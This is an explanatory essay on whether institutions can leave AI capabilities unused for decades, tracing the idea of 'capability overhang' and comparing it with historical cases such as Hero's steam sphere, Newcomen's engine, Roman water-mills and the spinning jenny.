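# Whether Institutions Can Leave Large AI Capabilities Unexploited for Decades

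## What it means to leave a capability unexploited

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more than most people and organisations use them for. This gap is called capability overhang, and nobody knows how long it will last. It could close in a few years as workers learn the tools and employers rearrange jobs around them, or it could stay open for decades. Historians have long debated whether some earlier societies had a useful technology, such as steam power, within reach and left it unused. If those societies did, modern institutions might do the same with AI.

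Office work illustrates the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares AI models with industry experts using GDPval, a set of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. By January 2026, its model GPT-5.2 could complete about 70% of the tasks at an expert's level. Yet OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among people who used the paid Enterprise version of ChatGPT every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool and 12% had never used search. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI sells the product and wants people to use it more. They also leave out people who tried a tool once and then gave it up.

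Models have improved since then. As of December 2026, the strongest ones work as agents, carrying out long series of steps with software tools and little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle. As recently as February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that coding agents could reliably finish only some tasks of about half an hour. Ability still varies a lot between kinds of work.

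### Capability, use and what lies between them

A capability is what a model can do when set up competently, whether or not anyone sets it up that way. Use begins when people give the model real work and act on the results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as "technological potential" and distinguishes it from productivity and social value, since the consequences depend on the organisations, markets and rules around the system. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, thinks people confuse capability with use all the time. He told developers in June 2026 that today's models are "more capable than the things we're using them for" and that better models will not bring fast deployment everywhere.

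A complement is something else a technology needs before it is useful, such as a part, a skill, a law or a reorganised workplace. Scott's talk, which Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* summarises, gave an example from particle physics. Models can already propose new experiments, but running one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of expert labour, which a cleverer model doesn't provide.

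Waiting for complements is one cause of an adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and most of its potential users taking it up. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, has uses across most of the economy. It needs different complements in each trade, so its adoption can stall in many trades at once. The term differs from "general-purpose AI", which Bengio and colleagues use for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model could be general-purpose in their sense even if only programmers got much out of it.

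Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power before it answers. Capability is harder to determine than an engine's horsepower because the same underlying model can be mediocre in one set-up and impressive in another. The definition of capability therefore includes the phrase "someone competent", meaning that the set-up must be good but need not be the best that anybody will ever find.

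Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects to transforming the economy or surpassing people at most work, and it could last a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, separates technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as capability, was 2116, 69 years later. A year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the dates are unreliable. Still, the respondents clearly did not expect deployment to follow automatically from capability.

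### How "overhang" changed its meaning

In AI forecasting, "overhang" first referred to hardware. Sandberg (2010) used "hardware overhang" in *Why early singularities are softer* while summarising a conference talk he gave with Carl Shulman. They were answering a popular argument, which Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. According to this argument, processing power beyond that of a human brain will soon be cheap, human-level software will follow within about two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

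They replied that if software is the bottleneck, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, and by the time someone finds them there will be far more computing power than one human-level AI needs. For example, if the cost of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware was good enough, the money that would once have run one copy will run about a thousand (ten halvings, or 2¹⁰). The change after the breakthrough would be abrupt. If the software came early instead, the first system would use nearly all the hardware its builders could afford, and further growth would have to wait for more chips.

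AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in this sense, for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a closely related situation, in which new algorithms make far better use of existing computers. It cites a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. In one sense, then, the computers of 1988 could have done far more than they did, but nobody could have used that capacity at the time because nobody had the algorithms.

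The word "overhang" later took on another meaning. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones used the word in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* for a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not, because no one realised they could. The unused resource in this case was largely money that big companies had not yet thought to spend. The hardware meaning persisted in the debate about pausing AI development, where the worry is that chips would keep improving during a ban and allow a sudden jump once it ended. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for precedents and found none. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that even researchers and friends of its author meant different things by the term, and recommends avoiding it or defining it every time.

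The term "capability overhang" applied the idea of unused capacity to models rather than computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used it to mean abilities that nobody had yet found in a finished system. When GPT-4 came out, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how far the model's abilities extended. He wrote that the public would discover both the abilities and their possible misuses over the following years.

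In January 2026 OpenAI applied the term "capability overhang" to adoption. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as "the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value" that most people, businesses and countries are capturing from them at scale. Two variants followed within days. *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote of an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else".

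If every office in the world used AI equally badly, the gap that *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) describes would be zero, but the gap in OpenAI's original definition would be large. The original definition is better for a question about decades because it compares people with the technology, not with each other. Its weakness is that usage logs don't measure value. In practice, OpenAI compares its heavy users with its median users, who use about a seventh as much of the model's reasoning, and concedes that this is an imperfect proxy.

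A standing gap is an overhang that lasts for decades. It may last because something blocks adoption outright, or because capability keeps advancing and people never catch up even though they adopt it steadily. Catch-up is the closing of an overhang, whether gradual or sudden.

### Undiscovered, unadopted and shallowly used

People who talk about an overhang may mean any of three situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

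A capability may be undiscovered because nobody has tried to use it, or nobody has tried in the right way. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a forum post from the period of GPT-5, argues that people learned most of what they know about GPT-3's abilities after its release, and that more of newer models' abilities remain unknown because companies would rather build the next model than study the last. A sceptic in the replies asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation, and said that the failures they had seen, such as on difficult bugs, looked like a plain lack of intelligence. The post's author gave techniques but no task, and said that people would know much more about using these models in three years, just as they now knew more than three years before. That is a fair inference from the record, but it doesn't show how much capability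 remains undiscovered.

A capability may instead be well known but unadopted. For example, a hospital's managers may have read about a tool that drafts discharge letters and believe it works, but have no budget for it or no permission to give it patient records. Whole countries can be in a similar position. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

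Shallow use is harder to see, because the institution has already adopted AI. It pays for the licences, and staff log in and ask the model to tidy up their prose. OpenAI distinguishes access to AI from agency, which is people's ability and incentive to put it to real work. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI will count this institution as a user, so reported adoption could approach 100% while the overhang barely shrank.

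The remedies differ too. Testing finds hidden abilities, money and permission resolve many cases of non-adoption, and fixing shallow use may require a manager to redesign someone's job. But the three situations also contribute to one another. Clark expected users to uncover GPT-4's abilities through "a process of collective discovery", and people who only ask a model to fix their grammar will not uncover many of them.

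### Four tests

An institution, past or present, has ignored a useful capability only if four things are true.

1. The thing worked. It did the job repeatedly, with the materials and skills of its day, and not only in a demonstration.
2. It would have paid at the prices of the time, with the cost of its complements included.
3. People able to use it knew of it.
4. They still did not use it.

The tests apply to engines as well as language models, and they rule out a lot. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware overhang fails the test that the capability already worked, because the software does not exist yet. Clark's undiscovered abilities fail the test that people knew about the capability. Shallow use must be judged task by task. If a firm uses AI for its emails but not its accounts, only the accounts could count as unexploited.

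Whether using the capability would have paid will usually be the hardest question to settle. It helps to count a missing complement at what it would have cost to provide. An engine that needed a grade of metal no smith of the day could make fails the test, because the metal could not have been bought at any price. If the engine needed only a ruler's permission, which would have cost almost nothing to provide, it passes, and the ruler's refusal is what needs explaining.

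The Enterprise figures do not clearly pass, because they establish only that some people did not use a tool. GDPval suggests that models of that generation could do a lot of office work, at least as separate test tasks. But it is unclear whether the 19% knew what the data tool could do, and the figure does not show that they would have benefited from using it. A receptionist who has no spreadsheets, for example, leaves nothing unexploited by ignoring the tool. OpenAI does point to a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which those who used advanced features such as data analysis reported saving more time. This is some evidence that non-users would benefit too, but the savings are the workers' own estimates, and people who work with a lot of data would both use the tool more often and gain more from it, regardless of whether it would help their colleagues.

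## Why ancient steam devices were never put to work

Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer of the first century AD, described a hollow sphere that spun when steam rushed out of it. People often cite it as proof that an earlier society ignored a useful technology. Steam engines transformed Britain some 1,700 years later, so Rome seems to have missed a chance to industrialise. In the British Library article *Ancient steam engines*, Toth (2020) comes close to this view, crediting the engineers of Alexandria with inventing the steam engine and finding it surprising that they did not recognise its potential.

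Ancient steam devices had little practical potential for anyone to recognise. Hero's steam-driven sphere could do almost no work, and the engine that later drained British mines ran on a different principle. Even that engine would probably have lost money almost everywhere in the Roman Empire.

### Hero's sphere

Keyser translates Hero's one-paragraph instructions in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*. A fire heats a closed cauldron of water. A bent tube carries steam from the lid into a sphere, which turns on the end of that tube and on a solid pivot opposite. Two small bent nozzles on opposite sides of the sphere point in opposite directions. As steam escapes through them, the recoil spins the sphere, much as water spins a garden sprinkler.

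The sphere turns very fast but with very little force. Keyser points out that the joint where the steam enters must either leak steam or fit so tightly that friction slows the sphere. The sphere is also too light to keep a steady speed when its load changes, and at over 1,000 turns a minute it spins too fast for simple gears to harness.

In *Hero's steam engine*, Lewis describes five years of building working versions of the engine. The best reached 5,400 turns a minute. Lewis slowed it with a worm gear, a kind that Hero knew, so Keyser was too pessimistic about gearing. But the machine needed 15 to 18 seconds to lift 200 to 300 grams by half a metre, a power of about a tenth of a watt. A labourer can sustain roughly 75 watts, as much as about 750 of these machines.

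Fuel was a problem too. Lewis found that as little as 0.0128% of the heat became useful work. At that rate, a machine that matched one labourer would burn more than 100 kilograms of dry wood an hour. Lewis calculated that an ideal version could reach 1% and burn under two kilograms an hour, but someone would still have to cut and carry the wood and tend the fire.

Keyser thinks Hero meant the sphere as an experiment to refute Aristotle, not as an engine. Aristotle had argued that nothing can move without something outside it to push against, so a man sitting in a boat cannot drive it along by blowing. The sphere, in Keyser's view, refutes this because it turns with nothing outside to push against. But Hero compares the sphere with another of his devices, in which jets of hot air spin dancing figures inside an altar. Lewis quotes his explanation that the air turns the figures on "meeting with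 resistance from the sides of the altar", which suggests that Hero still thought much as Aristotle did. Toth's suggestion that Hero's machines were mostly for banquets and temples requires less guesswork. Under either explanation, the sphere did not need to produce useful power.

People did use steam where it could do a useful job. Anton Howes's *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?* describes a simpler device, a metal vessel that blew a jet of steam through a narrow spout. From the Middle Ages to the 17th century, craftsmen pointed it at a lamp to get a hotter flame for fine metalwork and bending glass pipes.

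### How Newcomen's engine worked

The English inventor Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful piston engine near Dudley Castle in 1712, to drain a coal mine. Its power came from the weight of the air. A heavy wooden beam rocked like a seesaw, with a piston hanging from one end and the rods of a mine pump from the other. The piston moved inside an upright cylinder, open at the top, which stood above the boiler. Carr and Cowart (2012), in *Thermodynamic Modeling of 18th Century Steam Engines*, describe the cycle, which went like this:

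1. The pump rods outweigh the piston, so they sink and pull it up. Steam from the boiler, at barely more than atmospheric pressure, fills the cylinder beneath it.
2. The steam valve closes and cold water sprays into the cylinder. The steam condenses into a little water, which leaves a partial vacuum.
3. The air above the piston now presses much harder than the thin steam below. It drives the piston down, and the other end of the beam rises and lifts water up the shaft.
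4. The steam valve opens again. Fresh steam pushes the warm water out through a drain and any stray air out through another outlet, and the pump rods sink once more.

Rolt and Allen's *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (1977) reports that Newcomen counted on a useful pressure of about 9.5 pounds per square inch. On the Dudley engine's 21-inch piston, that gives about 3,300 pounds of force. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* says the engine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons from a depth of 153 feet. This works out at about five and a half horsepower, and the University of Houston gives the same figure. Newcomen's engine was some 40,000 times as powerful as Lewis's model, though it was also far larger.

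Newcomen's engine was still very inefficient by later standards. Each spray of cold water chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. Carr and Cowart calculate that even improved versions used only 1.3 to 1.4% of the coal's energy to lift water. That is hardly better than Lewis's theoretical limit for Hero's sphere, so inefficiency alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other didn't. Newcomen's engine gave the slow, strong strokes a pump needs, and it stood next to a supply of coal.

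### The parts and skills that Rome lacked

A Roman craftsman would have recognised many parts of Newcomen's engine. Rolt and Allen describe a copper boiler with a lead dome, a wooden beam, leather flaps for valves and a brass cylinder. No machine of the time could bore the cylinder, so workmen smoothed it by hand. Newcomen sealed the gap around the piston with leather under a layer of water, and later builders replaced the leather with hemp. Ancient engineers also had pistons, in small pumps that Hero described.

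Making large cylinders was harder. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, points out that European states had spent three centuries competing to cast better cannon, which are strong metal tubes closed at one end. The Romans had no such use for large cylinders, so they had no practice in making them. They also lacked cast iron, the usual material for Newcomen's pistons. Devereaux allows that they might have cast every part in bronze, though this would have caused other problems.

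English workshops also struggled to build steam devices. In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump made of brass, copper and bronze pieces, soldered or riveted together. *July 2, 1698* (2018), an article by the American Physical Society, explains that the pumps were prone to exploding because nobody could yet machine tight joints, and that they burned too much fuel to be economical in mines.

It is less clear whether Rome also lacked essential scientific knowledge. In the usual account, which Howes sets out, the steam engine grew from 17th-century research on air pressure. Evangelista Torricelli argued in the 1640s that air has weight, Otto von Guericke lifted heavy loads by pumping the air out from under a piston, and Denis Papin found that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum. *Innovation and Technological Diffusion*, an economic history of early steam engines, holds that the modern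 steam engine would never have emerged without the discovery of the vacuum.

Howes has come to doubt this. In 1615, decades before Torricelli's work, the French engineer Salomon de Caus published a design for a solar fountain. The sun heated copper vessels by day, forcing water out, and the vessels sucked up more water as they cooled at night. The fountain used air pressure, even though de Caus didn't believe a vacuum was possible. Keyser describes a small Greek device, probably from the late second century BC, in which warming a closed vessel drove water out and cooling it drew water back in.

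Still, although Newcomen may not have needed the science, he probably needed years of tinkering to turn that effect into an engine. According to the Hopkin Thomas Project, he spent about 14 years on development. Luck may also have helped him. According to a friend of his, whose story Howes repeats, Newcomen was cooling the cylinder from outside when some solder melted and cold water leaked in. The steam condensed much faster, and from then on he sprayed the water inside.

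### Why the first engines paid at coal mines

Devereaux argues that if a Roman had somehow built a Newcomen engine, it would have had no profitable use. Early engines burned so much fuel that they could outcompete people and animals only where fuel was extremely cheap. Moving coal was expensive before railways, and an engine that burned timber would soon have used up the trees nearby. A deep coal mine, however, had both fuel on site and water that needed pumping.

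Britain had deep coal mines partly because it had few trees left. People turned to coal for heating and cooking from the 16th century. Miners exhausted the seams near the surface, and by the late 1600s the deeper mines needed better pumps. The Romans burned some coal but relied mainly on wood, and the deep mines they drained were mostly for precious metals.

The choices of later mine owners partly support Devereaux. In 1823, the owners of a Yorkshire coal mine bought a Newcomen engine, although James Watt's much more efficient design had existed for almost half a century. Carr and Cowart report that they chose it because it was cheaper and the mine had plenty of waste coal. But Newcomen engines also ran far from coal. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* describes fuel as a great cost to mine investors in Cornwall, and Rolt and Allen mention an engine at a Derbyshire lead mine in 1756.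 Evidently, valuable enough ore could pay for the fuel. Perhaps a Roman silver mine could also have paid for its fuel, though Rome had no coal mines to keep engine builders in business while they improved the machine.

Pumping alone would not have made steam a general-purpose technology. Watt and others produced engines that could turn a shaft smoothly, but these were useful only with machines that could exploit their power. Devereaux finds such machines in textiles, where spinning fibre into thread took 80% or more of the labour of making cloth. A spinning wheel makes one thread at a time, so attaching an engine to it gains almost nothing. The spinning jenny of 1765 worked many spindles at once, so more power could produce more thread. Roman spinners used drop spindles, weighted sticks twirled by hand, and Roman looms were too slow to have used much more thread anyway. Rome's water-mills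 ground grain, and Devereaux thinks mechanising this work further would have brought only slight gains.

### One narrow path or many

Jason Crawford finds this chain of lucky circumstances hard to believe. In The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, he doubts that people would still live in a pre-industrial world 300 or 1,000 years later if Britain had had little coal, because inventors of the period were making progress on so many problems at once. In his view, there were several routes to industry, and Rome was far from all of them. It lacked the spinning wheel, the horse collar, cast iron, the mechanical clock, the printing press and Arabic numerals, among other things. Rome had barely begun to exploit wind, water and animals, so it had little reason to start on coal.

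Only one industrial revolution ever started independently, so comparing cases cannot settle the question. Devereaux admits that he cannot rule out other paths to one, and Crawford's thought experiment rests on intuition. They disagree much less about Rome itself. Both think it lacked necessary complements, but they differ over how specific those were.

Crawford's list of missing inventions doesn't explain why the Romans hadn't invented them, and Keyser complains that explanations of this sort beg the question. Rome had the materials and an obvious use for several of the items. It had no printing press, although it had presses for wine and olives, skilled metalworkers and plenty of texts to copy. It also had wool and a great deal of spinning to do, but no spinning wheel. The list may also be too long, because few Roman texts survive and new finds can only push the earliest known dates back.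 For example, Crawford includes the windmill, but Keyser credits Hero with inventing one, which according to Lewis pumped air into an organ.

This is a good objection to the claim that Rome *couldn't* have industrialised, but it doesn't show that Rome ignored steam power, since people can't reject an invention like the spinning wheel if nobody has thought of it. Keyser's own answer is that many ideas, even buttons, take a very long time to find, though they are easy once you know them. Howes seems to agree. The writer Derek Thompson summarises the third part of Howes's series (2022) as saying that people so rarely try to improve things that easy improvements can go unmade for centuries.

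### A demonstration is not a usable capability

Hero's sphere fails the first two of the four tests for an unexploited capability. It spun with the materials of its day, but it could not supply useful power, and it took more labour to run than it saved. It passes the other two tests, because Hero's readers knew about it and nobody put it to work. People tend to remember only these last two facts, which is probably why the story sounds like neglect.

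The Newcomen engine also fails as an example of a capability Rome left unused, because nobody there had one. Making it profitable would have required large foundries and probably a coal industry, which is far more than a ruler's permission or a single missing part.

Whether a device is useful can depend on the job. Savery's pump was useless in deep mines, but Howes found that people used it to feed fountains, drain marshes and raise seawater for saltworks, and that engineers were still improving it almost a century later.

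A demonstration shows that an effect is possible, whereas a usable capability does a job reliably at a price worth paying. An AI Impacts post suggests that the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed completely after three weeks. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The post's author did not check its patterns rigorously and put the chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong at about 50%.

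AI Impacts adds that new technologies tend to improve quickly after a bad start. Hero's sphere did not, probably because nobody had reason to run one every day and find out what was wrong with it. Newcomen's engine was also poor, but it was profitable in at least some places from the beginning, and builders had put up more than 1,400 of them by 1800. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton measured fifteen engines near Newcastle and found that on average a bushel of coal raised 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot. An engine he designed in 1774 raised 9.45 million. The Cornish treatise puts Watt's engines at 17 to 20 million.

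### When an AI capability resembles Hero's sphere

An AI capability would be like Hero's sphere if it impressed an audience but cost more to use than it saved. The computing power would be like the sphere's fuel, but checking the results may cost more than the computing.

Suppose that a person can do a task at a cost of *h*. A model attempts it at a cost of *c*, someone checks the result at a cost of *v*, and the result is good with probability *p*. If it is bad, the person does the task from scratch. The average cost with the model is then *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so using it saves money only if

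*p* × *h* > *c* + *v*.

Suppose the task costs $100 by hand, the model costs $1 to run and 70% of its results are good. If checking costs $30, the average total is $61, including redoing the bad results by hand, and the model is worth using. If checking costs $80, because the checker has to redo most of the reasoning, the total is $111. An office that refuses to use the model in the second case isn't leaving a capability unexploited, even though the model usually gets the task right. Mistakes the checker misses weaken the case for the model further.

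An AI capability differs from the ancient steam sphere once it repeatedly does real work and saves money even after the cost of checking. Coding agents have probably passed that point for a good deal of work, partly because programmers can run automatic tests, which keep checking fairly cheap. The worst fault of early steam engines was how much coal they burned, which mattered least at a coal mine. Software may likewise be where AI's errors matter least, because tests can catch many of them. Work that only an expert can check, slowly and by hand, is more like a mine far from any coal, where fuel was expensive.

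AI differs from steam in one important way, which is how improvements reach customers. A mine owner who wanted Watt's improvements had to pay for a new engine or for alterations to the old one, whereas an AI company can improve a model and offer it to all its customers at once. A task on which AI loses money this year could become profitable next year without the customer installing anything. Any claim that an institution is right to leave an AI capability unused should therefore include the date to which it applies.

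## Whether cheap labour kept machines out of use

Hero's steam-driven sphere could do no useful work, so the Romans lost nothing by ignoring it. The water-mill is a better test of whether ancient societies neglected their inventions. It was good at grinding grain into flour, a slow job that people had to do almost everywhere. Yet for most of the 20th century, historians believed that the Greeks and Romans knew about the water-mill but hardly used it. The usual explanation was that they had plenty of cheap or enslaved labour.

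### Finley's argument

The historian Moses Finley made the best-known case in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965), arguing that rich Greeks and Romans had the capital and skills to mechanise but no reason to. They lived on rents and gained status by owning land and spending lavishly in public, not by making flour more cheaply. Slaves and former slaves managed many of their larger businesses. Finley wrote in *The Ancient Economy* (1999, first published in 1973) that technical progress, productivity and even efficiency "have not been significant goals since the beginning of time".

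Slavery may also have affected the owners' attitudes. *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015), a blog post, quotes Finley citing the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who was told by a Louisville merchant that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" found in the free states. Finley warned that the American comparison needs care because ancient slavery worked in a different setting.

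Jon Elster, who reviewed Finley's books in the London Review of Books, found the emphasis on motives convincing. One of Finley's examples was the Pont du Gard, a Roman aqueduct bridge in southern France, which he called a fantastically expensive way to bring water to a fairly unimportant town. The Romans would pay for impressive engineering when it supplied fresh water and displayed their power.

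Finley's argument combines two explanations, either of which could be true without the other. If owners did not care about costs, they would have ignored the water-mill even where it saved them money. If labour was too cheap for a mill to compete, ignoring it was good business, whatever the owners valued. Elster also found a contradiction in Finley's argument. Finley once asked how much technology could have grown before machines ran on something other than muscle, and then remarked that the water-mill, which did run on something else, "received little application".

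Both explanations assume that Roman water-mills really were rare.

### The missing mills

Surviving texts mention few water-mills before the fourth century AD and many afterwards. In 1984 the Swedish scholar Örjan Wikander showed that this was largely because the kinds of text changed, rather than because building surged. As Andrew Wilson explains in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, much of the surviving Greek and Roman literature is poetry, drama, history or philosophy, whose writers had little reason to mention mills. Law codes, saints' lives and monastery charters appeared later, and they mention mills often because they deal with property and daily life.

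Most of the ancient mills that archaeologists had found by 1984 dated from the second and third centuries AD, but no surviving literary text from those centuries mentions a water-mill.

Over the next 22 years the number of known mill sites tripled. Wilson counted them by century and found an even clearer peak in the second and third centuries, with a fair number in the first and fourth. The early Middle Ages had far fewer per century. This could also be an accident of survival, so Wilson checked for survival biases. Rivers change course and wash mills away, which should have destroyed more Roman mills than medieval ones. Roman stonework lasts better than wood, but many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden too, and archaeologists can identify a mill of any period from its millstones.

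The most striking site is Barbegal in southern France, where a complex of the second century AD had 16 water-wheels. The wheels have rotted away, but pieces of the carbonate that the water deposited on them survive. In *The second century CE Roman watermills of Barbegal*, Sürmelihindi, Leveau and colleagues analysed the chemistry of successive carbonate layers and found that the mills regularly stopped for several months. These stoppages make it unlikely that Barbegal supplied a city with flour all year round, as earlier scholars had thought. The researchers suggest that the mills made hardtack, a dry biscuit that keeps well, for ships in the nearby harbours. Whoever paid for Barbegal evidently thought 16 wheels were worth building even if they ran for only part of the year.

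The Romans also used water in mining. Flohr's *Innovation and invention* (2021) describes how they released large volumes of it to wash away soil and expose metal ores, and built substantial aqueducts to supply it. In underground mines they used wheels and screws to lift water out. According to Wilson's *Machines, power and the ancient economy* (2002), water power was in wide and varied use by the first century AD. The large-scale washing of ores stopped in the third century, which may have hurt the whole economy, so a society can also lose a technology it once used heavily.

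In 2000 the archaeologist Kevin Greene re-examined Finley's case in the same journal. His paper, *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, rejected the picture of general stagnation, which Flohr reports has been losing support since the 1980s. The new evidence also counts against Jason Crawford's view that Rome had barely begun to exploit water.

Finley was right about some things. Flohr finds that spinning and weaving changed little in antiquity, that most improvements in farming were in how people organised it, and that, apart from water power, new methods in manufacturing mostly improved the quality of goods rather than the quantity. The number of water-mill sites doesn't show what share of Roman flour they produced, and horses and mules turned many of the mills in Italy. Water-mills may also have taken a long time to spread. Wilson mentions written evidence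 of them from the third century BC, but sites become numerous only in the first century AD. Some of this apparent delay could be due to another gap in the evidence, since the earliest mills are the hardest to find.

Cheap labour was probably a weak obstacle to the water-mill because the mill saved so much labour. Even an early medieval mill gave about two horsepower, roughly what 20 labourers can sustain. Slaves also cost money, since their owners had to buy and feed them. Low wages are a much stronger obstacle to a machine that saves only part of one person's time.

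### How the wage decides whether a machine pays

The spinning jenny was a machine of that kind. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver from Lancashire in northern England, developed it in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out a loose strand of cotton with one hand and turned the wheel to twist it. The jenny had a single wheel that turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps that drew out all the strands together.

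A spinning jenny for home use soon had 24 spindles. The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, puts its price at about 70 shillings, when few spinning wheels cost more than one shilling. Allen estimates from spinners' earnings that a woman using this jenny made about three times as much yarn an hour as she had with a wheel.

Suppose a woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. With a jenny she can make the same yarn in 33 days, which saves her 67. Repairs cost 84 pence a year, and the machine lasts ten years.

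- If a day of her time is worth 6¼ pence, she saves 417 pence a year, or 333 after repairs. The jenny pays for itself in two and a half years.
- If her day is worth 3 pence, she saves 200 pence a year, or 116 after repairs. The jenny takes more than seven years to pay for itself.

The jenny is equally good in both cases. Allen reports that money invested in other English trades earned about 15% a year. A buyer who wants that return should buy the jenny only if a day's spinning is worth more than about 3¾ pence, so a woman who earns 3 pence a day would be right to keep her spinning wheel.

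### The jenny in England, France and India

By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 spinning jennies. France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The French knew about the machine, so ignorance can't explain the difference. In 1771 John Holker, an English exile who had become a French inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny. The French copied it and officials promoted it, but women who spun at home did not take it up.

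Allen argues that they were right, because French labour was cheap compared with machinery. His calculation uses the same method as the example above, with wages from the late 1780s.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Days' wages needed to buy one | 134 | 311 |
| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous |
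| Time to pay for itself | 2.5 years | 8.75 years |
| Yearly return on the purchase | 38% | 2.5% |

The return in the last row is the interest rate *r* at which ten years of savings are worth exactly what the jenny cost:

price = Σ (yearly saving) / (1 + *r*)^*t*, for *t* = 1 to 10.

England's 38% return is far above the 15% that money could earn elsewhere, and France's 2.5% is far below it. For India, Allen gets −5.2%, so ten years of savings would not have covered the jenny's price. The Indian figure is the least reliable of the three. Allen had no Indian price for a jenny, so he estimated one from an index of other prices, and he assumed that women earned half as much as men. There is no record that anybody in India considered using the jenny.

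Many of the European numbers are estimates too. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them. He based the cost of repairs on a hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. Given this uncertainty, he also recalculated the return assuming that the jenny doubled or quadrupled output, and that women spun for 30% or 50% of full time instead of 40%. England's return ranged from 12% to 59%. France's reached 15% only in the most favourable case, and India's never rose above 7.3%.

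If Allen is right, prices also help explain where people invented machines. He reckons that the jenny cost no more than £500 to develop and required no new science. But inventors had little reason to spend even £500 on a machine that nobody nearby would buy. This is one possible reason why easy inventions go unmade, though it applies only where the invention would have lost money.

### Whether French spinners should have bought it

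Allen's result depends heavily on what a woman does with the time the jenny saves her. He assumes that she makes the same amount of yarn as before and stops. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that she would then leave an expensive machine idle for 332 days a year. They assume that she keeps working 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn. Using Allen's prices and wages, they get a return of 138.8% in England and 53.5% in France. On these figures, French spinners should have bought jennies too.

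Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the machine was still much more profitable in England. He also argued that spinners probably worked only long enough to reach a target level of consumption.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider doubt that high wages for hand spinners led to the invention of the spinning jenny. For *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, they collected records of what hand spinners in Britain earned. In a later paper, *Losing the Thread*, they added more than 1,500 observations and concluded that spinners earned little even compared with other working women. They also found that neither wages nor the price paid per pound of yarn changed in a way that could explain the timing of the jenny's invention.

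Allen's *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) replies that the records show low earnings because most of the women worked part-time. Recorded earnings for the 1750s range from 0.2 to 16 pence a day, which suggests very different working hours. Many of the records also come from spinning schools and charities, whose spinners were probably slower than average. Allen adds that low women's wages would have made the jenny less worth buying, since it saved only women's labour. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that wages were high. If they were low, something else must explain why the English bought so many jennies.

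The two sides also disagree about working hours. Allen relies on an observer who said a healthy single woman could spin a pound a day, and a woman with a family only two and a half pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider say archives show a difference of no more than 10% between married and single women. They think many women spun full-time whenever they could get fibre and had no better-paid work. Working hours matter for France as well. If a French woman had spun for 250 full days a year, the jenny would have returned about 42% at Allen's prices, even if she used all the time she saved for rest.

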